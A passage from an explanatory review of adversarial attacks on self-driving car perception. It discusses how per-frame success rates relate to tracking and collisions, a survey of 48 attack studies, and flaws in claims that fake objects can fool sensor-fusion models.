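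Zhu and colleagues also moved the boards out of position, and the success rate stayed at about 90 per cent with errors of 15 centimetres and 12 degrees. Varying the driving speed from 5 to 20 miles per hour made little difference. But all 351 frames came from repeated drives in two places, and frames from one drive are nearly identical, so the number of separate drives and places is a better guide to the uncertainty than the number of frames.

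### From a missed box to a crash

A perception error matters only if it changes what the car does. In the usual sequence, as described in *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, planning predicts how they will move and chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. Each stage relies on the one before, so an early mistake can affect braking, but a later stage can also correct it.

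The per-frame success rate does not determine how an attack affects tracking, which links detections over time. Suppose an attack hides a car in 20 of 40 frames, recorded at 10 frames per second. The success rate is 50 per cent however the hidden frames are arranged. If the attack hides the car in every other frame, a tracker can easily fill the gaps. If it hides the car in 20 consecutive frames, the car disappears for 2 seconds, during which a vehicle behind it at 54 kilometres per hour travels 30 metres.

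Tracking can also make an attack more dangerous. Zhu and colleagues explain that driving systems often ignore an object until they have detected it several times in a short window, to avoid braking for false alarms. A few correct detections at close range may therefore be discarded or come too late. With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a car at 54 kilometres per hour needs 15 metres to stop, so detecting an obstacle at 10 metres doesn't prevent a collision.

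Zhu and colleagues tested this step by feeding their perception results into the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform. Without the attack, the car stopped 8 metres before the parked vehicle, but under attack it hit the vehicle in both scenes. The collisions are much stronger evidence of danger than a success rate per frame, but two collisions in two independent tests would be compatible with a true collision rate as low as about 22 per cent.

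Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception from 2019 to 2025. Only seven attacked systems that combine sensors, five targeting the detection of other objects and two the car's estimate of its own position. Of the 48 studies, 41 included attacks on the sensors' input, and only 15 included real-world tests. The reviewers found no study of attacks that degrade perception gradually, since researchers almost always measured immediate effects. These counts are approximate because the review omits *Sensor Adversarial Traits* and lists the wrong dataset for *Fusion Is Not Enough*.

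In their review, Khan and colleagues added a fake pedestrian to a camera image and matching points to the LiDAR data, and reported that a fusion model accepted it with a confidence of 0.74. But the model they name, PointPillars, uses only LiDAR in its standard form, so the result doesn't establish that matching fakes can deceive a fusion model. *Cross-Modal Phantom* also used PointPillars, so its 85.5 per cent success rate measures how often a LiDAR detector accepted the fake points and isn't evidence that a fusion model would accept them.

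Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested their roof objects in four simulated driving situations, such as a vehicle cutting in, but reported only the detector's mAP, which doesn't measure driving failures even when the detector runs in a simulator. A system-level test would count collisions, or record the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead, over many complete drives with and without the attack. For attacks that make the detector report nonexistent objects, it would count unnecessary emergency stops and compare them with the number on clean data.
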